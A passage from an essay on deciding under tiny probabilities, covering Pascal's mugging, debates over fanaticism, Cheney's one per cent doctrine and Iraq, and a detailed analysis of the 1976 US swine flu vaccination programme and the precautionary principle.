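One per cent is a small probability but not a tiny one, and few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Following the formula leads to stranger choices when the probability is almost zero and the possible harm or benefit is enormous. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007.

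In a version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, then according to the formula it is rational to hand over the wallet for a promised reward worth more than a trillion wallets.

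Pascal could reply that a larger promise is less believable. This justifies keeping his wallet if a promise ten times as large is always at most a tenth as likely to come true. But it isn't obvious why the probability should always fall that fast. The mugger can name enormous numbers in a few words, and to refuse, Pascal would need to be more certain that the mugger is lying than people can reasonably be about almost anything.

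In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested ignoring chances below about one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day. Monton set his threshold far lower, at about one in two quadrillion.

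Ignoring probabilities below a very low threshold would avoid many versions of Pascal's mugging, but it would not affect the one per cent doctrine, because 1% is above the threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude 1% would also exclude the risks that lead people to wear seat belts and buy fire insurance.

Thresholds also give different answers depending on how someone describes the risk. A 1% chance of an attack over ten years is about a one in 365,000 chance on any day. A government that used Buffon's threshold could ignore the danger each day and so ignore it for the whole decade. To avoid this, it would have to add up the daily risks before applying the threshold, but then it would need a rule for which risks to add together.

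### Reckless or timid

Hayden Wilkinson (*In Defense of Fanaticism*, 2022) defends following expected value even in extreme cases, arguing that the alternatives are worse. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly larger benefit. Anyone who always accepts such trades will eventually prefer a tiny chance of something enormous to a certain modest good. Anyone who rejects that preference must refuse one of the trades, although it looks as attractive as the others. Wilkinson also argues that avoiding fanaticism can make a decision depend on events it cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

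Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reach a less one-sided conclusion in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten happy years that has a 99.9% chance of working. He then keeps offering new exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999.

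| Exchanges | Chance that the ticket works | Years of life if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros |
| 50,000 | 1 in 5 billion trillion | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros |

Each exchange seems good, but a person who makes all 50,000 is almost certain to die at once. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends making them all. A theory that tells the person to stop must at some point reject a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, and they call such a theory timid. The only other alternative is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

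Later writers have found problems on both sides. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024), Jeffrey Sanford Russell shows that the general principles behind some arguments for fanaticism, including Wilkinson's, are inconsistent with fanaticism, although more limited versions of the principles might still support it. Petra Kosonen argues in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) that someone who ignores small probabilities can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

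Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Expected Value, to a Point*. He starts from a weak rule that forbids choosing an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that, because people are always very uncertain about how well the rest of the world will go, this rule often requires them to choose the option with the highest expected value. When the probabilities are extremely small, the rule no longer requires this, and people may choose the safer option.

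We can judge the one per cent doctrine without settling these disputes. It is mistaken even on Wilkinson's view, which is the most favourable to acting on small chances. On that view, Cheney should take a one per cent chance of catastrophe seriously, but he should multiply the harm by 0.01 rather than treat it as certain.

### Small chances on both sides

Pascal could also reply to the mugger that the next stranger he meets may be a wizard who will punish him horribly for giving in to threats. If he has no evidence for either story, he has no reason to act on one and ignore the other. The watch rule raised the same problem, because punishing innocent residents might itself create saboteurs.

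Invading Iraq could have provoked the attack it was supposed to prevent. In the National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies judged that Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being because he feared giving it a stronger reason for war. They thought he would probably attempt such attacks if he believed his government was about to fall, and that he might turn to al-Qaeda for help as a last chance for revenge.

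Applied consistently to Iraq, the doctrine contradicts itself. Officials would have to invade because they must treat a 1% chance that Saddam will arm terrorists as a certainty, but they would also have to stay out because the same rule applies to a 1% chance that the invasion will make him do so.

The formula covers both dangers, because r is negative when a policy increases the risk. Suppose that Saddam, if he had weapons, had a 1% chance of attacking if left alone and a 5% chance if invaded. With a 90% chance that he had weapons, invading would raise the chance of an attack from 0.9% to 4.5%. If inspections reduced the chance that he had weapons to 26%, invading would raise the chance of an attack from 0.26% to 1.3%. Invading makes an attack five times as likely in both cases, so arguing over whether the weapons existed could not settle whether an invasion would make Americans safer from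 them.

Supporters of the war could answer that the danger of leaving Saddam alone would continue for years, while an invasion would end it. If the chance of an attack was 1% each year, the total would reach about 18% over 20 years, well above the 5% from invading. But if the chance was 1% over the whole period, invading was much more dangerous. The agencies had low confidence in their judgements about when Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction and whether he would attack the United States.

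## The 1976 swine flu vaccination: precaution against an epidemic that never came

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a new strain of influenza. About 45 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme in December, and the epidemic never came. As with Iraq's suspected weapons, officials had to decide before they knew whether the threat existed. But here the suspected threat was a virus rather than a person, and the burden of vaccination fell on the people it was meant to protect.

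### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey that had just filled with recruits after the Christmas holidays. Many of the sick men had A/Victoria, the common influenza strain that winter. But on 4 February a recruit died, and laboratories found that he and four other soldiers had a virus that normally infects pigs. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 soldiers who died or went into hospital with this virus, and estimate from blood tests that it infected 142 to 230 recruits. None of the patients interviewed had been near pigs in the previous six months, so the virus must have passed from person to person.

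The virus then disappeared. The last of the 13 went into hospital on 9 February. By 19 March investigators had confirmed 301 influenza infections in the surrounding region, but all were A/Victoria, and nobody had found the new virus outside the camp.

Experts were alarmed because the virus resembled the one they blamed for the 1918 pandemic. That pandemic killed about 546,000 Americans, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, and young, healthy adults suffered most. The two viruses had similar surface proteins, which meant that few people under 50 would have any immunity. The similarity did not show that the 1976 virus was as deadly as the 1918 one. No laboratory could test for that, and viruses of this type had caused only mild illness in the 1920s.

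Experts also had little evidence that a new strain would spread. Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist who advised the government, reportedly argued that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain. This argument has the same gap as the statistic about Casio watches at Guantánamo. Suppose ten new strains infect people, one causes a pandemic, and nine die out after infecting a few hundred people who never get a laboratory test. Historians would know only about the one that caused a pandemic, so it would seem that new strains always cause pandemics, when the real chance was 10%.

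### From "two to twenty percent" to "will"

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote the official history of the programme, *The Swine Flu Affair*. They interviewed members of the committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for controlling epidemics. When the committee met on 10 March, most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though one leading virologist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought it very likely. No member told the others a number, because they regarded such figures as personal judgement rather than science.

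Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memorandum to his superiors describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioning the deaths of 1918. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Within five days, officials had begun treating a chance of perhaps one in ten as a certainty, much as Dick Cheney later recommended for nuclear terrorism.

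Mathews had also treated two separate uncertainties as one. For a repeat of 1918, the virus had to both spread and be exceptionally deadly. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of both was 1%, and if each had a 2% chance, it was 0.04%.

Mathews had asked how probable a pandemic was, and an official had answered "unknown". He took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was enough reason to act. He later explained that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. But an official who never estimates a probability cannot notice when it has fallen.

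President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and asked for a show of hands. Everyone supported vaccination, although one participant later regretted keeping quiet about his doubts. Ford then announced that nobody knew how serious the threat was, but that "we cannot afford to take a chance with the health of our nation". Congress provided $135 million.

### Forty-five million injections

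Vaccinations began on 1 October, about three months late. Insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until Congress passed a law addressing their liability. Trials had shown that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fever, so the programme began with adults.

On 11 October three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day. If a million people of that age had a harmless injection, more than 100 of them would die within a day. The three deaths were therefore very weak evidence against the vaccine, but Millar gave these figures only after the panic had started.

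The evidence of a real side effect came from Minnesota. In late November a doctor there reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and occasionally death. A state official telephoned the CDC, where a doctor showed no interest in an isolated case. Within a week the official had learned of three more cases, one of them fatal.

Some of these cases were bound to occur by chance. The syndrome affects about two people in 100,000 each year, according to the 2020 review *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza Vaccination?* At that rate, 40 million people would have about 90 cases in the six weeks after an injection even if the vaccine was harmless. The CDC therefore asked neurologists in 11 states about vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, a comparison that analysts at Guantánamo never made. The syndrome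 seemed more common among the vaccinated, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme.

In January 1977 the CDC's advisers estimated that vaccination had made the syndrome 11 times as likely. The risk was about one in 105,000 for getting it and one in two million for dying from it, or about 430 cases and 22 deaths among 45 million people. Later estimates are similar or lower. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, gives one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. A 1984 reanalysis led by the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir put the figure at about half that, and a 1991 study of records in Michigan and Minnesota found slightly less than one per 100,000.

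Studies of later influenza vaccines have found a smaller increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, or none. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* reports between 0.2 and 0.5 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinations in Italy. But *Assessing the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in older adults* reports that a vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus, caused about 2.3 extra cases per 100,000 doses among older people in England, more than twice the rate in 1976. RSV returns every winter, so the vaccine protects people from a disease they may well catch. Almost nobody could benefit from the swine flu vaccine in 1976, because the virus was not spreading.

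### Vaccine in the refrigerator

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the advisory committee, wanted the government to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared, instead of vaccinating everyone at once. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies.

Sencer and his staff replied that an epidemic would move too fast. Air travellers could carry the virus across the country in days, and people needed two weeks after an injection to become immune. The CDC expected a pandemic strain to be widespread in less than two months, while a vaccination campaign would take two or three. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and at first supported Ford's plan, argued in June that trained volunteers could vaccinate a whole neighbourhood in a day or two. Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still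 defended his opposition to stockpiling.

Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) write in *Managing and reducing uncertainty in an emerging influenza pandemic* that officials early in an epidemic must weigh an uncertain threat against the small but nearly certain harm of acting. A decision tree, which lists each choice with its possible results, can show the value of waiting. The following numbers are illustrative.

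Suppose there is a 10% chance of an epidemic that would kill 20,000 people without a vaccine. Vaccinating everyone beforehand would prevent 12,000 of these deaths. The campaign does as much harm as 1,000 deaths, counting side effects, money and the other health work it displaces. If an epidemic is coming, there is an 80% chance that the virus will reappear somewhere during the summer. Officials who wait can still prevent 10,000 deaths if this warning comes, but only 5,000 if the epidemic starts without it. The cost of making the vaccine is small enough to ignore.

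| Choice | What happens | Chance | Total harm, in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | Epidemic | 10% | 9,000 |
| | No epidemic | 90% | 1,000 |
| Make the vaccine and wait | Epidemic after a warning | 8% | 11,000 |
| | Epidemic without warning | 2% | 16,000 |
| | No epidemic | 90% | 0 |
| Do nothing | Epidemic | 10% | 20,000 |
| | No epidemic | 90% | 0 |

The average harm is 1,800 deaths from vaccinating everyone, 1,200 from waiting and 2,000 from doing nothing. Waiting is best because what officials learn over the summer can change their decision. If the summer is quiet, the chance of an epidemic falls from 10% to about 2%, and they can leave the vaccine in storage.

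The result depends on how much harm delay does. If Sencer was right and late vaccination would save nobody, waiting is no better than doing nothing, and officials should vaccinate everyone at once. In the example, if an epidemic came, waiting would lead to an average of 3,000 more deaths, and a needless campaign does as much harm as 1,000 deaths. The action threshold for vaccinating at once is therefore a 25% chance of an epidemic.

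Counting only deaths from side effects would make the case for vaccinating at once much stronger. At one death per two million injections, vaccinating 150 million people would kill 75. With a 10% chance of an epidemic, vaccinating at once would be better if waiting would lead to more than 675 extra deaths if the epidemic came. With a 1% chance, that number would have to exceed 7,425.

The programme vaccinated only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks, which gives Sencer some support. But there was no epidemic to make people hurry, and one state health commissioner said he could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks if the danger had become real.

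Neustadt and Fineberg blame Sencer more for tying the decision to order the vaccine to the decision to use it than for fearing delay. The manufacturers needed an order in March to secure enough fertilised eggs to grow the vaccine, but the government could have decided later whether to inject it. It could have announced a trigger for using the vaccine when it placed the order, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Alexander had asked the committee what evidence would make them switch to stockpiling, and nobody answered.

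### The precautionary principle

Ford's announcement was an example of precautionary reasoning. The precautionary principle turns such reasoning into a general rule, but its supporters disagree about what the rule should be.

The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to this. It means officials should not have ignored the outbreak at Fort Dix just because a pandemic was uncertain, but it does not help anyone decide whether to give people the vaccine or store it.

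The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until whoever proposes it shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule forbids every option, including inaction. Nobody could have proved the swine flu vaccine safe in advance, because a trial with 5,000 volunteers would have had only about a 5% chance of revealing a side effect that strikes one person in 100,000. Nobody could have proved that it was safe to leave the population unvaccinated either, so the rule would have forbidden both.

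Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. This happened in March 1976, when officials exchanged family stories about the 1918 flu. One had heard from his father about troops burying the dead in Pennsylvania. But nobody warned President Ford that the vaccine might have serious side effects.

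One reply to Sunstein is that the burden of proof should fall only on new human activities, not on natural events. This would make the principle consistent, but it would forbid vaccinating against the epidemic, even though deaths from a natural virus matter as much as deaths from a vaccine. More promising replies limit when the principle applies or what it can recommend.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took the first approach in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about any gains they give up by playing safe, and the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes. The dangers they consider must also be realistic, which excludes the promises of Pascal's mugger.

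A pandemic was a realistic danger in 1976, since the virus had already passed between people. If stockpiled vaccine would arrive too late in the worst case, Gardiner's rule might favour injecting everyone. But his conditions may not have held. The experts had rough probabilities, even if they refused to share them, and a campaign that endangers healthy people gives up more than a minor gain.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), instead requires precautions to be proportionate. A precaution must be consistent, so the standard of evidence used to justify it must not also rule it out because of its own dangers. Precautions should also be efficient, so people should prefer the less harmful of those that are consistent. This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, because a speculative side effect need not block a response to a better-supported threat.

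Doctors had given influenza vaccines for years with few known serious effects, so vaccination could probably pass the test of consistency. Efficiency favours storing the vaccine if that would have protected people almost as well as vaccinating them. The verdict under Steel's version therefore depends on the disputed question of how fast an epidemic would have spread. Sunstein accepts a narrow principle against catastrophes, so he is closer to Gardiner and Steel than his attack on the strong version suggests.

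### The smoke detector principle

The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has a different argument for tolerating mistakes on the side of caution. The body's defences, such as vomiting and panic, often start when there is no danger. Nesse argues that natural selection favours easily triggered defences because a false alarm usually does little harm, while a missed danger can be fatal. He calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with false alarms from burnt toast to have a detector that never misses a fire.

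Suppose 1,000 homes have three fires a year, and each undetected fire does $100,000 of damage. If an alarm catches a fire in time, the household loses only the cost of responding to it. All the homes have the same type of alarm, which can be either sensitive or less sensitive.

| Alarm | Fires caught | False alarms | Yearly cost at $5 per alarm | Yearly cost at $500 per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
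| Sensitive | 3 of 3 | 5,000 | about $25,000 | about $2.5 million |
| Less sensitive | 2 of 3 | 500 | about $103,000 | about $351,000 |

If each alarm wastes $5 worth of a family's time, the sensitive one is much better, even though more than 99.9% of its alarms are false. If each alarm brings out a fire engine at a cost of $500, the sensitive one is much worse. The two are equally good when each alarm costs about $22. The principle therefore justifies a low hit rate only when false alarms are cheap.

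It also fails if false alarms make people stop listening. If a third of the families with the sensitive alarm take out the battery, it will catch only two fires in three on average, no more than the other alarm. The CDC had been one of the most trusted federal agencies before 1976, and Neustadt and Fineberg feared that people might now take its warning of the next disaster for another false alarm.

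The principle gives considerable support to preparing for swine flu. The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans. If the programme could have prevented 15,000 deaths in a similar pandemic while causing about 20 deaths from side effects, it would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of such a pandemic was more than one in 750. But this compares vaccinating people only with doing nothing. Another option was to store the vaccine and wait for signs of an epidemic, just as a family that hears an alarm can look in the kitchen before running into the street.

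Nesse's argument also concerns a single body that bears the harm from both false alarms and missed dangers. When a government locks up innocent people to protect everyone else, the harm from false alarms falls mainly on the people it locks up.

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, points out that caution can also prevent learning. A walker who always detours around moving grass, in case it hides a snake, never learns how often it does. The West Coast army commander had this problem in 1942 because he removed the people he suspected. Health officials in 1976 could still learn whether the virus was spreading, because most of the world remained unvaccinated and they could watch for it there.

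### Had the epidemic come

A fair judgement of the programme has to depend on what officials knew when they decided, not on whether an epidemic followed. If the chance of an epidemic was 10%, a sensible precaution would look unnecessary nine times in ten.

One way to test a criticism is to ask whether it would still be fair if the virus had returned in November. One of Sencer's colleagues had warned him what people would say if the government stockpiled the vaccine and a pandemic came: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". Sencer would then have had to explain why he ignored a known danger. Even under the actual programme, parents might have asked why there was only enough vaccine to give one child in 12 the two doses they needed. Ford went ahead although his advisers told him he could not win politically whatever happened. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that Ford wanted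 to protect public health rather than win votes.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the decision by arguing that "when lives are at stake, it is better to err on the side of ...". They add that if the virus had been spreading, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. But they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating because of Fort Dix alone deserves serious debate.

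An economic study from the time suggests that a large programme was defensible, but not one for everybody. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet found that, with a 10% chance of an epidemic, offering the vaccine to the whole population would not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over could be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. The actual national rate was well below that.

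Some criticisms of the officials would be fair even if the epidemic had come and their programme had succeeded. They should have given Ford their probability estimates, decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it, and said in advance what evidence would change their minds.

Officials also learned more between March and October. By late June there had been no outbreak anywhere since Fort Dix, even in the southern hemisphere, where winter had begun. This did not rule out an epidemic, because in 1918 a spring outbreak at an army camp had come months before the widespread epidemics of late summer. But the months without an outbreak should have lowered the estimated probability of an epidemic at least a little, which made the case for waiting stronger than in March. The advisers reconsidered stockpiling in June and rejected it, partly because state officials said their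 plans had gone too far to change. That was a practical difficulty rather than evidence of an epidemic, and it might not have arisen if the plans had included a trigger from the start.

### A risk that people could refuse

The watch rule and most of the real policies it resembles impose a burden on people who show a sign. But in the vaccination programme, the government asked everyone to accept the same small risk, and anyone could refuse. Most people did not have the injection, and adult vaccination rates ranged from about 10% in some places to 80% in others. Nobody lost a job or a home for refusing, and having the injection did not suggest guilt.

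The people in charge also shared the burden of vaccination, which gave them a reason to take it seriously. Ford and his family had their injections on television. The officials who removed Japanese Americans in 1942 never risked being sent to the camps, so they could more easily ignore the harm.

People who agreed to the injection would themselves have been safer in an epidemic, whereas imprisoning an innocent man protects only other people, if it protects anyone. Experts doubted that even widespread vaccination could stop influenza from spreading, so they aimed mainly to protect the people who were vaccinated. This made it easier to leave the choice to each person, because someone who refused mostly endangered himself.

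Consent justifies a risk only if people know about it. When officials suspected a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome in December, they did not yet know how large the risk was, so they could not write an honest consent form. That was a major reason for stopping the programme, even though the risk turned out to be very small.

Although the people vaccinated shared an equal risk, the harm they suffered was very unequal. Almost all of them had nothing worse than a sore arm, but a few hundred developed a paralysing illness. In January 1976, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines, arguing that society owed them something because vaccination also protects the community. A member of the Surgeon General's staff sent the proposal back with "This is not a problem" handwritten on it.
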